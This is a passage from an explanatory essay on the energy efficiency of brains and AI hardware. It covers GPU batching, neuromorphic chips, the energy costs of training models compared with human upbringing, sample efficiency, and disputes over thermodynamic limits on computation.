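where k is the energy needed to load the parameters once and m is the extra energy for each request. As b grows, k/b shrinks towards zero and the energy per token approaches m.

For a model with 100 billion 16-bit parameters, k is 18.7 joules, the energy needed to load all the parameters at the H100's 11.68 picojoules per bit. The arithmetic for one token takes about 0.1 joules. The processor also has to read the intermediate results stored for that user's conversation, which users can't share. If those results total a gigabyte, reading them takes another 0.1 joules, so m is about 0.2 joules.

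This model needs four H100s, each with 80 gigabytes of memory and a memory bandwidth of 3.3 terabytes a second. The time in the table is how long the four chips take to read the parameters and every user's stored results. The wait for each token is at least this long.

| Batch size | Joules per token | Milliseconds per token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.9 | 15 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 16 |
| 100 | 0.39 | 23 |

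Batching 100 requests instead of 1 cuts the energy by a factor of almost 50 but makes each user wait about 50% longer for each token. The table leaves out the time needed to gather a batch. If 20 requests arrive each second, the hundredth arrives five seconds after the first. Operators avoid most of this delay by letting new requests join a batch that is already running, which works only if enough people are using the service.

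At two tokens per word, a language model handling one request at a time uses 38 joules per word, about six times the 6 joules for human speech. With a batch of 100 requests, it uses 0.8 joules per word, roughly an eighth of the human figure. The model and the person use equal energy per word at about seven simultaneous requests. Much of language models' energy advantage over speakers therefore comes from serving many people at once, which no speaker can do.

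Measurements on newer hardware are consistent with this. Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do the Joules Go?*, ran 46 models on H100s and B200s. In ordinary conversation on one B200, the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen 3 32B used 0.209 joules per token with 128 requests in a batch and 0.151 joules with 512. These results give a k of about 10 joules and an m of 0.13. Two measurements will always fit a formula with two unknowns, so they don't test whether the formula has the right form. But this k is reasonably close to the 6 joules it would take to load 32 billion parameters at the H100's rate, and the power the chip draws whether or not it is moving data may explain some of the difference.

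Chung and colleagues found that larger batches cut energy per token by a factor of 3 to 5, far less than 50, probably because even their smallest batches were fairly large. In the example above, a batch of eight already achieves 87% of the possible saving.

Memory also limits batch size, because each user's stored results take up space. Qwen 3 32B's answers were about 11 times as long when it solved problems step by step, so only 128 requests fitted on the B200 instead of 512, and the energy per token rose to 0.312 joules. For GPT-OSS 120B, adding a second accelerator raised the largest possible batch from 64 to 2,048 and reduced the total energy used.

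Latency limits can reverse which of two hardware generations uses less energy. When Chung and colleagues required a token at least every 50 milliseconds, one Qwen model used 53% less energy on two H100s than on one newer B200, because the H100s could run batches of 128 within the limit and the B200 could run batches of only 64.

### One stream of input

A machine that serves only one stream of input, such as a robot acting on its own cameras, has a batch size of one, so it uses the full energy of loading the parameters at every step. In the example, that is 18.9 joules instead of 0.39. The arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time while data arrives from memory.

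Small batches waste energy in other ways too. A GPU multiplies numbers in blocks of fixed size and fills empty places with zeros. Karfakis and colleagues found that an A100 running a small model on small batches performed up to 64 times as many multiplications as it needed, and that this padding accounted for as much as a fifth of the energy that varies with activity. Number formats that save energy in a data centre may not do so with small batches. Chung and colleagues found that, with batches of 8 to 16, 8-bit versions of models typically used 30% more energy than 16-bit versions, partly because converting between formats takes extra work.

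The designer of a single-stream machine can still recover part of the saving. When the whole input is available at the start, the processor can handle all its tokens together, so reading a 1,000-word document takes only one load of the parameters. The reply still needs a fresh load for each token. The designer can also choose a smaller model. At 4 bits per parameter, loading an 8-billion-parameter model takes 0.37 joules, so a single user uses about as much energy per token as each of 100 users sharing the larger model.

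Another option is a mixture of experts, a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token. One such model in the study by Chung and colleagues used 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time, though all 30 billion still had to be in memory. It needed about 3.6 times less energy per token than an ordinary model of similar size.

### Neuromorphic chips

Neuromorphic hardware is designed to avoid fetching data from memory, doing unnecessary arithmetic, or both. *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* (Chiel, Coggan and colleagues, 2026) describes some chips that imitate the analog behaviour of neurons and others that use standard digital circuits.

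Event-driven spiking chips, such as Intel's Loihi 2, compute only when a spike arrives. Each of their many small cores holds some neurons and the synapses that feed them, and the cores exchange messages only when a neuron fires. If 2% of the neurons fire in a given step, the chip can skip 98% of the multiplications and their memory reads. The saving disappears if most neurons fire in most steps, because every message also has to carry an address.

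Event cameras, which Riaz describes, apply the same idea to vision. Each pixel sends a signal only when the light falling on it changes. An ordinary camera with a million pixels, recording 8 bits per pixel at 30 frames a second, produces 240 million bits a second even when nothing in view changes. Suppose each signal from an event camera takes 40 bits to give the pixel's position and the time. If 1% of the pixels change between frames, the event camera produces 12 million bits a second, a twentieth as much. If more than 20% change, as they might when the camera moves quickly, it produces more data than the ordinary camera.

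Placing memory and logic together shortens the distance data has to travel. One way is to store a model's parameters in the fast memory on the processor, which on the A100 takes about an eighth as much energy to read as HBM. This memory takes up a lot of space because each bit needs six transistors. The H100's main cache holds only 50 megabytes, so a model with 100 billion 16-bit parameters would fill the caches of 4,000 H100s.

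Other designs put small processors inside the main memory chips, which are much denser. *Sangam* (2025), a proposal of this kind, found that reading the memory cells used most of the energy, while computation and communication together took only about 5% to 20%. Moving the processor closer therefore reduces the energy spent moving data, but the energy needed to read the cells remains.

Analog arrays avoid reading the cell as a separate step. *Energy Efficient Software Hardware CoDesign for Machine Learning* (2026) describes the general approach as doing arithmetic directly within the memory. Each cell in an analog array stores a parameter as its electrical conductance, or how easily current flows through it. When the circuit applies an input as a voltage, the current through the cell equals the voltage times the conductance, so it represents the input multiplied by the parameter. The currents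 from all the cells in a column add up on a shared wire. An array of 1,000 by 1,000 cells does a million multiplications and additions in one step.

The rest of the computer is usually digital, so 1,000 inputs must be converted to analog and 1,000 outputs back to digital. Each conversion takes far more energy than one analog multiplication, so the array saves energy only because each conversion serves 1,000 multiplications. Electrical noise also limits the precision, and conductances can drift after they are set. Olin-Ammentorp describes avoiding these conversions as one of the most promising directions for neuromorphic research.

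### Hala Point

Intel's 2024 Hala Point system is a test of the claim that brain-like hardware approaches the brain's efficiency. Intel calls it the world's largest neuromorphic system. It has 1,152 Loihi 2 chips with 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, and it draws at most 2,600 watts. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Intel Hala Point* gives its peak speed as 20 quadrillion (2 × 10^16) operations a second.

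| | Hala Point | Brain, 10^14 synapses | Brain, 10^15 synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picowatts per synapse | 20,000 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Operations per synapse per second | 156,000 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Picojoules per operation | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.029 |

Hala Point draws 10^5 to 10^6 times as much power per synapse as the brain. But each of its synapses can operate about 200,000 times as often as one in the brain, so its energy per operation falls within the brain's range. Chip makers usually count a multiplication and an addition as two operations. If the peak figure was counted that way, the energy per synaptic operation doubles to 0.26 picojoules, which is still within the brain's range.

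Most of the caveats favour the brain. As with the GPUs, the comparison uses the machine's peak and the brain's average. Hala Point's extra speed can't make up for having fewer synapses. A circuit that is 200,000 times as fast could in principle do the work of 200,000 synapses in turn, but it would need the strength of every one, and fetching those from elsewhere would bring back the data movement that the design was meant to avoid. Matching the brain's 10^14 synapses without this fetching would take about 780 Hala Points, which would together draw 2 megawatts.

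The value of such a machine for a single stream depends on how much power it draws when mostly idle. Suppose Hala Point could run a 100-billion-parameter model for one user at 100 tokens a second. It would be working at a thousandth of its peak rate of operations. If its power fell in proportion, each token would take 0.026 joules, far less than on a GPU. If it kept drawing 2,600 watts, each token would take 26 joules, more than the H100s need. Event-driven hardware saves energy only if its inactive parts use very little. The brain falls well short of that ideal, since at least half of its energy goes to keeping neurons ready to fire.

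### The position of GPUs

By late 2026, neuromorphic products were used mainly for sensing. Riaz cites event cameras that track space debris and a processor that the Australian company BrainChip sells for low-power cameras and sensors. Intel reports that Ericsson Research has applied Loihi 2 to making telecom equipment more efficient. These results are useful, but the tasks are very different from running language models in data centres. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026) write that nearly all of the industry's investment still goes into transformers, the type of network behind language models, running on GPUs. They treat sparse, event-driven computation as part of a research programme for the coming decade.

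Batching probably explains much of this. A data centre with plenty of users already uses each fetch of the parameters for many requests, so a chip that removes the fetch saves little. Batching also reduces the benefit of sparse activity. If each request needs a random 1% of the parameters, a chip handling one request can skip 99% of them, but 100 different requests handled together need 63%.

Memory density is the other large obstacle. Hala Point spreads its 128 billion synapses over 1,152 chips, or about 110 million per chip. A single MI455X can hold 432 billion 8-bit parameters, more than three times Hala Point's total number of synapses. Anyone running a large model on Loihi 2 has to buy and connect more than a thousand chips, regardless of how much energy each operation uses.

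GPUs also suit the models that people train today, which consist mostly of dense multiplications. Riaz notes that GPUs are exceptionally good at these. A spiking chip needs a network with sparse activity, so its users may have to redesign or retrain a model before they can save energy. Riaz expects a range of specialised neuromorphic chips to work alongside GPUs, each where its efficiency matters most. The best candidates for these chips are small, low-power devices that handle one stream of input and spend most of their time watching unchanging scenes.

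## The energy and data needed to learn

People and machines need energy to learn a skill as well as to use it. A brain drawing 20 watts uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in 20 years, and a body drawing 100 watts uses about 17.5. The figure for the body is somewhat high, because small children use well under 100 watts, but the machines' energy use varies by far more than this error.

### Upbringings and training runs

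Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, measured the energy used to train Olmo 3, a family of openly published language models from the Allen Institute for AI. They recorded the GPUs' power draw more than once a second and multiplied it by 2.09 to cover the rest of the servers and the cooling. The base model with 7 billion parameters took 315 megawatt-hours, and the one with 32 billion took 1,515.

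Most other figures are estimates. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's xAI, used 310 gigawatt-hours. It calculated the GPU-hours from xAI's public statements, which it describes as often vague. *Position* (2026) puts the training of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, at 1.07 gigawatt-hours, and *Apertus 1.5* (2026) puts that of the first version of the Swiss model Apertus at roughly 5 gigawatt-hours. Meta published the GPU-hours for its 2024 model Llama 3.1 405B, which come to 21.6 gigawatt-hours at the chips' rated 700 watts.

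| Training run | Gigawatt-hours | Equivalent upbringings, at 17.5 MWh each |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, base model | 0.32 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.07 | 61 |
| Olmo 3 32B, base model | 1.5 | 87 |
| Apertus 1.0 | 5 | 290 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.6 | 1,230 |
| Grok 4 | 310 | 17,700 |

These rows cover different equipment. The Llama and Apertus figures count only the accelerators, so the whole installations probably used about twice as much energy. The DeepSeek estimate assumes that the chips drew half their rated power and that the building added 10%. Epoch AI assumes that chips draw three-quarters of their rated power and multiplies by about 2.4 to account for everything else. Its method would raise the DeepSeek-V3 estimate to 3.6 gigawatt-hours. Even so, the smallest model in the table used as much energy as 18 upbringings.

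The largest models trained since Grok 4 have probably used more energy. Ostrovsky reports in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that the power needed to train a leading model has roughly doubled every year. But developers rarely publish how much energy training took. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) found that fewer than 0.2% of the 2.1 million repositories on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, include any energy or emissions figure.

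Experiments, failed runs and other development, rather than the final run, took 82% of the GPU-hours that went into Olmo 3. Morrison and colleagues estimate that the whole project used 12.3 gigawatt-hours, about as much energy as 700 upbringings.

Olin-Ammentorp found a much smaller gap. He estimates that 25 years of human life take as much energy as training a model with 10 billion parameters. A person using 100 watts would use 22 megawatt-hours in 25 years, but training Olmo 3 7B, a smaller model, took 14 times as much. Much of the difference probably comes from the amount of training data. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token, so the energy grows with the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Training Meta's smallest Llama 3.1 model, which has 8 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens took about 1,000 megawatt-hours. At the same rate, 22 megawatt-hours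 would train a 10-billion-parameter model on only about 260 billion tokens. His estimate may therefore suit older models trained on less data, but it understates the energy needed to train current models of that size.

### Altman's argument

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, defended AI's energy use by comparing it with the energy needed to raise a human. He was speaking in New Delhi on 20 February 2026 at Express Adda, an interview session that The Indian Express hosted during the India AI Impact Summit (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *Altman’s AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak*). *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes him as saying, "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human." Altman counted 20 years of life and the food eaten in that time, then added the evolution of the 100 billion people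 who have ever lived.

Outlook Business' *Sam Altman argues AI training is energy-efficient* reports that Altman thought it unfair to compare the energy used to train a model with the energy a person uses to answer one question. He preferred to compare the energy a person and a trained model each use to answer a question, and said AI had probably already caught up on this measure.

That conclusion compares only the energy used per answer and leaves out training on both sides, including upbringing and evolution. In June 2025, Altman had put ChatGPT's energy use at 0.34 watt-hours per answer. A 20-watt brain uses that much in about a minute. If only the extra watt of mental effort counts, a person can think for about 20 minutes on the same energy. So the claim is plausible for many questions, if the model's answer is as good as the person's.

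The energy used to raise a person can put the energy of training a model in proportion, but the comparison depends on what the upbringing includes. If growing, transporting and cooking food takes ten times the energy the food contains, which is a high assumption for many countries, 20 years of eating takes about 190 megawatt-hours. The total is much higher if it includes everything else a society uses energy for. Epoch AI's figures for the United States imply 81 megawatt-hours per person per year, or 1.6 gigawatt-hours over 20 years. That is slightly more than it took to train the Olmo 3 32B base model, while training Grok 4 took as much energy as about 190 such upbringings.

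This wide boundary favours the machine. The American total counts the energy in fuel, while Grok 4's figure counts electricity, and gas-fired power plants lose around half of their fuel's energy as heat. A consistent comparison would also count the energy used to make the chips, though this seems to matter less. Morrison and colleagues attribute about 4% of Olmo 3's emissions to making hardware, a rough estimate because GPU makers don't disclose the data. As with the American writer's emissions, using a machine wouldn't save most of the energy of an upbringing if the person would have grown up anyway.

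Including evolution adds an enormous amount of energy if we assign all of it to one person. If 100 billion people lived for an average of 30 years at 100 watts, they used 2.6 billion gigawatt-hours, more than eight million times the estimate for Grok 4. But all of them inherited the results of evolution, so we can also divide the total equally among them. Each person's share is then 26 megawatt-hours, or about one and a half times the energy used in one upbringing.

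Language models also inherited those results. In a fuller quotation in Gizmodo, Altman includes the people who worked out science. Children learn science from teachers and books, and language models learn it from many of the same books. The people who wrote those books had ancestors too, so counting those ancestors adds the same energy to the totals for humans and models.

Unlike training, evolution can't set the strength of each connection individually, because the genome holds too little information. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of up to 2 bits each, or 750 megabytes in total. The lower estimate of the brain's storage, 59 terabytes, is almost 80,000 times as large. Genes instead carry instructions for building a brain and for how it should learn. Developers do something similar when they run experiments to choose a model's design and training method, so a comparison that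 includes evolution for the person should include those experiments for the machine.

### Copies and uses

Developers can copy a trained model onto as many machines as they like, while every child has to learn from the beginning. If 17,700 copies of Grok 4 each do as much work as one person, the training energy per copy equals the 17.5 megawatt-hours of a person's upbringing. With more copies, the model takes less energy to train per copy than a person takes to raise. Counting only the brain's energy use raises the break-even point to about 89,000 copies, and counting all the energy an American uses lowers it to about 190.

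The same calculation can be done per answer. Suppose a person works for 80,000 hours over a career and answers a question every five minutes. They would give 960,000 answers, and their upbringing would add about 18 watt-hours to the energy used for each. Grok 4's training adds less than that once the model has given 17 billion answers. Ostrovsky reports that ChatGPT had roughly a billion weekly users in June 2026. If each asked ten questions a week, a service of that size would reach 17 billion answers in less than two weeks. At the same rate per user, a service with 100,000 users would need more than 300 years.

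For popular models, then, the training energy per use is small. Ostrovsky estimates that a free chatbot takes about 0.6 watt-hours to respond to a 100-word message, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. But a model's training energy is spread only over the uses it gets before a successor replaces it, whereas a person can use an education for a whole career. Developers can save training energy by starting from an existing model. Training Apertus 1.0 further to produce *Apertus 1.5* took about 1.1 gigawatt-hours, compared with 5 for training the original from scratch.

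### Words heard and tokens read

Training uses so much energy mainly because models are trained on so much text. A child who hears 20,000 words a day hears about 100 million by the age of 14. Llama 3.1 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which is about 7.5 trillion words at two tokens per word, or 75,000 times as many as the child has heard.

If a model with 100 billion parameters could learn what it needed by reading 100 million words once, training it would take 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. Llama 3.1's training achieved about 0.2 trillion FLOP per joule, and at that rate the model would use about 170 kilowatt-hours, or 1% of the energy of a human upbringing. Machines could therefore use less energy than people to learn, if machines could learn from as few words.

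Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given skill. The factor of 75,000 doesn't measure it, because the model and the child end up with different skills. Llama 3.1 supports eight languages and covers far more subjects than any teenager, but a five-year-old speaks fluently after hearing fewer than 40 million words.

The BabyLM challenge makes the comparison fairer by testing how well language models can learn from limited data. Since 2023, researchers have competed to train models on fewer than 100 million words, or fewer than 10 million in a harder track, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026). *BabyBabelLM* (2025) reports that 39% of the training text in the first round came from sources that resemble what children hear. Models may go through the text up to ten times, and there is no limit on FLOP, so a competitor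 can use a lot of energy to make up for having little data.

*Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) describes the results of the 2025 round. AMLM hard decay, a system by Edman and Fraser, won on language tasks in the 10-million-word track. It is a masked language model, which learns by filling in words hidden from a sentence, whereas most chatbots use models that learn to predict the next word. The system also adjusts which words it hides as training proceeds. Masking may suit small datasets because hiding different words turns the same sentence into a new exercise. Other strong systems combined masking with next-word prediction.

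One of the challenge's main tests, BLiMP, presents pairs of sentences such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. A good score shows that a model can learn grammar from roughly as many words as a child hears, but it is little evidence of whether the model could learn medicine or programming from so few. Another test, COMPS, covers knowledge of the properties of things. The fourth round, in 2026, keeps both word limits and adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*).

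It is harder to draw conclusions about children from these models. Many grammars fit a small amount of text, so the one a model learns depends heavily on biases built into its architecture, training method and starting parameters. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) argues that we can learn about human language from such a model only if independent evidence shows that people have the same biases. This matters much less to an engineer, because a model that learns from little data is useful whether or not it learns as a child does.

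### Vision, touch and inherited structure

Children also learn from much more than words. Zador and colleagues give the example of "heavy", a word a child hears after months of picking things up. A language model learns it from the words that appear near it. A human fingertip has about 240 touch receptors per square centimetre. Children learn cause and effect by acting on things and watching what happens.

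By a rough calculation, a child takes in more data than a language model. If the eyes send the brain ten million bits a second for 16 hours a day, they send about 370 terabytes in 14 years. Llama 3.1's training text was about 45 terabytes, at three bytes per token. But one second of vision is usually much like the next, so most of those bits add little. Children born blind also learn to speak fluently, so vision can't be essential for learning language from so few words.

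Interaction may matter more than the quantity of data. A child can ask about a word it doesn't know or drop a cup to see whether it breaks, while a model in ordinary training learns from data its developers have chosen. BabyLM has added optional tracks in which models learn from images as well as text, or by interacting with a larger model. Simplifying the language doesn't seem to be a solution, since *BabyBabelLM* cites experiments in English, French and German in which training on speech addressed to children did not consistently improve the models' grammar.

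Genes may also reduce how much a child has to learn. Even the genome's 750 megabytes could make a large difference if they make the brain favour the kinds of pattern found in language and the physical world. Nobody has separated this inherited advantage from the effects of richer experience, so it isn't clear how much better the brain's learning method itself is. Measured in words alone, children clearly need far less data to learn to speak than machines do to learn language.

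### Learning after training

People keep learning while they work, but most deployed models keep the same parameters until their developers release a new version. Zador and colleagues contrast a doctor, who improves with each patient, with a medical imaging system that becomes less accurate at a hospital with different scanners. The system can't use the images from those scanners to correct itself. Continual learning, the ability to add new skills over time without losing old ones, would solve this problem.

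Simply training a model on each new experience tends to damage what it already knows, because the same parameters serve many skills. The brain, by contrast, updates only the regions involved in an experience, according to Olin-Ammentorp. He wrote in 2025 that no method yet made such selective updates efficiently and effectively across all the parameters of a large language model. Separate updates for each user would also make batching harder, since users would no longer share parameters.

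Human learning also takes little energy at each step. The body uses 100 watt-hours in an hour of practice and 800 in a night's sleep, when the brain consolidates what it has learned. A language model's closest equivalent to practice is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Reinforcement learning and a smaller stage before it used 98 megawatt-hours for the reasoning version of Olmo 3 32B, as much as a human body uses in 112 years. Morrison and colleagues report that reinforcement learning raised scores by 8 to 13 points on instruction-following tests and by 5 to 6 points on complex reasoning. Models can therefore learn from their own attempts, but this learning happened before release and on a large scale.

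A deployed model can still learn temporarily from its context window, the text it can take into account at once. If a hospital puts its reporting rules in the prompt, a language model can follow them immediately without changing its parameters. Llama 3.1's window held 128,000 tokens, or about 64,000 words, roughly what a child hears in three days. The model loses this information when the conversation ends, unless other software saves notes and reloads them. Each reload takes memory and energy, whereas an experienced doctor needn't reread notes on every earlier patient.

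A model's parameters gain no knowledge after training ends, but a model that can keep notes can still add to what it knows. For such a model, Zador and colleagues go too far in concluding that it will never know more than it did when training ended. Notes probably work best for lessons that people can put into words, such as a new rule or a customer's preferences. They seem less suited to another of the paper's examples, a factory worker who notices that a machine has started to sound different. In October 2026, Zador and colleagues still listed continual learning as one of AI's main gaps, despite active research on it.

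Developers can also collect experience from many copies of a model and train the next version on it. A self-driving car that meets an unusual junction learns nothing from it until this training is done, but afterwards every car in the fleet can handle the junction. When a model has many users, such updates also take little energy per user. If a million people use Apertus 1.5, its 1.1 gigawatt-hours of continued training come to 1.1 kilowatt-hours each, which a human body uses in 11 hours.

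## How close brains and chips are to physical limits

Any device that erases information must release some heat, and in 1961 Rolf Landauer worked out the minimum. Brains and machines can both be measured against this limit. Some people have used it to argue that the brain is about as efficient as a computer can be, and others that the brain wastes nearly all of its energy.

### Landauer's principle and Carlsmith's bound

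A memory cell that stores one bit is in one of two states, 0 or 1. Erasing the bit means resetting the cell to 0 whatever it held before, so two possible states become one. This lowers the cell's entropy, a measure of how many states a system could be in. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings have to gain at least as much as the cell loses, and they gain it as heat. The physicist Jess Riedel, in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020* (2020), describes temperature as an exchange rate, because it fixes how much energy it takes to push a given amount of entropy into the surroundings. For one bit, the energy is at least

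E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvins and ln 2 is about 0.69. At body temperature, 310 kelvins, this Landauer limit is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. A 20-watt brain can therefore erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. Cold weather doesn't raise the number, because the brain sheds its heat into blood and skull, which stay warm.

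Carlsmith rounds this to 10^22 and uses it to cap the computing power a machine would need to match a brain. He calls this the limit method. If the brain erases at most 10^22 bits a second, and one FLOP is enough to reproduce whatever it does for each bit it erases, then 10^22 FLOP/s is enough. He thinks it unlikely that a machine would need more, but he doesn't consider the method conclusive.

The step from erased bits to FLOP is weaker, because a brain could in principle do a lot of work on a bit before erasing it. The physicist Jared Kaplan doubts that it does, in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan, January 23, 2020*. Computing without erasing requires carefully controlled conditions, and the brain is warm and noisy and relies on processes such as diffusion that always increase entropy. Riedel adds that perception discards a great deal of information. When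 a rock flies at someone's head, trillions of photons bounce off it, and the brain has to reduce the information they carry to a choice between dodging left and dodging right.

David Wolpert, a specialist in the physics of computation, accepts Landauer's bound only as a first approximation in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020* (2020). Landauer's formula covers one bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, in contact with one heat bath. A brain constantly takes in new information and runs many computations at once, and its bits are correlated. Wolpert thinks deriving a rigorous bound for the brain would take a large research project.

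All three physicists expect the brain's real computation to be far below the bound. Kaplan compares the method to capping the number of fraudulent votes in a US election at the population of the world. Much of what happens in a brain is cell maintenance, which produces entropy without computing anything. Riedel says the nerves that tell a leg to kick also use far more energy than the limit requires for such a simple message, and that some biological systems use billions of molecules to convey about five bits. Wolpert has calculated that ribosomes, which assemble proteins, come within a factor of about 100 of the limit, but he expects neurons to be much less efficient.

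The earlier estimate of 0.03 to 0.3 picojoules per synaptic operation also suggests that synapses operate far above the Landauer limit, since that much energy could erase 10 million to 100 million bits at the limit.

### Cannell's case for an efficient brain

Jacob Cannell, a writer on AI and computer hardware, argues in *Brain Efficiency* (2022) that the bare Landauer limit is the wrong standard because no useful computer could run at it. He tried to work out the least energy a practical machine would need to do the brain's work, to see how far AI hardware could improve on the brain.

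He starts from the requirement that a bit be reliable. An energy barrier separates a bit's two states, and the random motion of heat sometimes carries the bit across, with a probability of roughly exp(−E/kT), where E is the height of the barrier. With a barrier of 0.02 electronvolts (1 electronvolt, or eV, is 1.6 × 10^-19 joules), close to the Landauer limit, the bit is wrong almost half the time. At 0.1 eV the error falls to about 1%, and at 1 eV to around one in 10^17. A conventional computer loses all of a bit's energy as heat each time the bit switches, so switching a reliable bit takes about 50 times the Landauer limit.

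Sending a bit along a wire also takes energy. Cannell models a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, each of which uses as much energy as a switch to receive the bit and pass it on. At 1 eV per tile, sending a bit takes roughly 100 femtojoules per millimetre (a femtojoule is a thousandth of a picojoule). At 0.1 eV, it takes about 10. Wires on real chips fall in this range, which he counts as strong support for the model. He applies the same rule to the brain's axons and to its dendrites, the branches on which neurons receive signals. At an average of 10 bits a second, they would need about 1 watt for reliable signals, or 0.1 watts for less reliable ones. These figures imply about a million kilometres of wiring.

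The arithmetic also takes energy. Cannell thinks a synapse does something like an analog multiplication, with the result represented by the number of charged particles that flow. That number varies at random by about its own square root, so N particles can represent only about √N distinguishable levels. An 8-bit number has 256 levels, so it needs about 65,000 particles, or roughly 100,000 after allowing for errors. At 0.1 eV per particle, one multiplication takes 10,000 eV, or 1.6 femtojoules. The whole brain would need 0.1 to 1 watt for these multiplications.

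Adding the wires gives a minimum power of 0.2 to 2 watts. Cannell assumes the brain uses 10 watts, or 5 to 50 times the minimum, and concludes that it is probably within about a factor of ten of the limit for its size. At the usual figure of 20 watts, the brain uses 10 to 100 times the minimum. The minimum depends on size because a smaller brain would have shorter wires. A smaller brain would also have less surface through which to lose heat.

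The estimated energy of a multiplication depends heavily on the assumption of 8 bits, because each additional bit of precision quadruples the number of particles needed. At 4.7 bits, the earlier estimate for synapses, a multiplication would need only about 700 particles. Cannell replies that the most precise synapses dominate the average, and that artificial networks need 5 to 8 bits per parameter to learn well. But even if the multiplications used no energy, his minimum energy for the wires would still put a 20-watt brain only 20 to 200 times above the limit. His conclusion therefore depends more on the wires than on the precision of synapses.

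He also points out that the predicted 100,000 particles match the number of ions that enter a neuron when a synapse is active. Georgiev, Kolev and colleagues (2020), in *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex*, use a figure of 380,000 sodium ions for each packet of chemical messenger. Pumping these ions out takes about 127,000 molecules of ATP at 0.4 eV each, or 8 femtojoules, which is only five times Cannell's minimum for a multiplication. But the brain as a whole uses between 150 and 1,500 femtojoules for each packet released, assuming that one in five arriving spikes releases a packet. So the flow of ions at a synapse may be close to his minimum, but most of the brain's energy goes elsewhere.

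### The objections

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, estimated in 2021 that the brain uses roughly half a million times the energy that thermodynamics requires. He restated his objection in 2023 in the comments on Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel's post *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*. A synapse releases about 10,000 messenger molecules to pass on one spike, and thousands of ions flow through the membrane and must be pumped back out. Each of these movements is irreversible, so he couldn't see how the brain's energy use could be even within a factor of 1,000 of the limit.

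Cannell answered that a synapse does much more than pass on a bit. It stores a weight, multiplies incoming signals by it, amplifies the result and updates the weight, and doing this with analog signals takes many particles to overcome noise. Yudkowsky replied that this didn't explain why the brain needed 10,000 molecules. The noise argument does explain the large number if a synapse uses analog signals, but it doesn't show that a better-designed machine would have to use them.

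DaemonicSigil, a pseudonymous writer, develops that point in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023). A digital machine can multiply two 8-bit numbers and then discard the inputs, which means erasing 16 bits. At the Landauer limit this takes about 0.3 eV, some 30,000 times less than Cannell's 10,000 eV. Reliable bits don't have to take more energy, because before erasing a bit, a machine can in principle recover most of the energy that holds it in place. Moving a bit doesn't require erasing it, and a hard drive drifting through space, for example, carries its data any distance without using energy.

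Cannell replied in the comments that he had meant only conventional, irreversible computers, which recover none of this energy. He called the figure for multiplication nonsense because it ignored the design of real multipliers and their wiring.

By a rough calculation, a simple 8-bit multiplier with about 300 logic gates would use about 6 eV per multiplication if each gate erased one bit at the Landauer limit. That is less than a thousandth of Cannell's figure. If each gate instead used 1 eV for each of its four transistors, plus 10 eV for the wires attached to each transistor (Cannell's allowance for GPUs), the total would be about 13,000 eV, slightly more than his estimate for the analog version. The two sides therefore differ over whether a machine has to lose 1 eV at every switch and every nanometre of wire, and the choice between analog and digital matters little.

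### The dispute over wires

Cannell's claim about wires received the most detailed criticism. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, argues in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023) that the tiles don't exist in any useful sense. When a transistor slowly raises the voltage at one end of a short wire, the voltage rises along the whole wire almost at once. No part of the wire copies a bit from its neighbour, so the wire doesn't produce the heat that copying would require.

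Byrnes uses ordinary circuit theory to explain how much energy real wires use. Charging a wire to a voltage V dissipates energy in proportion to V². A normal transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably at room temperature, so chips use at least that voltage on their wires too. A 0.7-millivolt signal would be enough to stand out from the noise in the wire itself. By this estimate, wires use roughly a million times more energy than they need to, only because they share a voltage with the transistors.

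His formula gives about 11 femtojoules per millimetre at 500 millivolts, close to the lower end of Cannell's range. The match between Cannell's model and real chips is weak evidence for the model, because a standard calculation gives nearly the same number for different reasons.

*Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) reproduces a counterexample from the pseudonymous contestant spxtr, who calculated the energy lost in a commercial coaxial cable 100 metres long. If a transmitter puts in 1 watt at 5 gigahertz, the cable turns about 0.9 watts into heat. Its theoretical capacity, from information theory, is about 160 billion bits a second. The loss is therefore about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, nearly 200 times below Cannell's lower figure of 10.

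Cannell's answer depends on the fact that a coaxial cable is far too thick to put on a chip. In the comments on Byrnes's post, he called his use of the word "fundamental" regrettable and said he had meant a trade-off in which wires can save energy if they become larger or slower. As evidence, he pointed out that the brain's insulated axons and the copper wires on chips use similar energy per bit per unit of length, though evolution and engineers arrived at them separately. This claim is more defensible, but it describes an observed pattern rather than a physical law.

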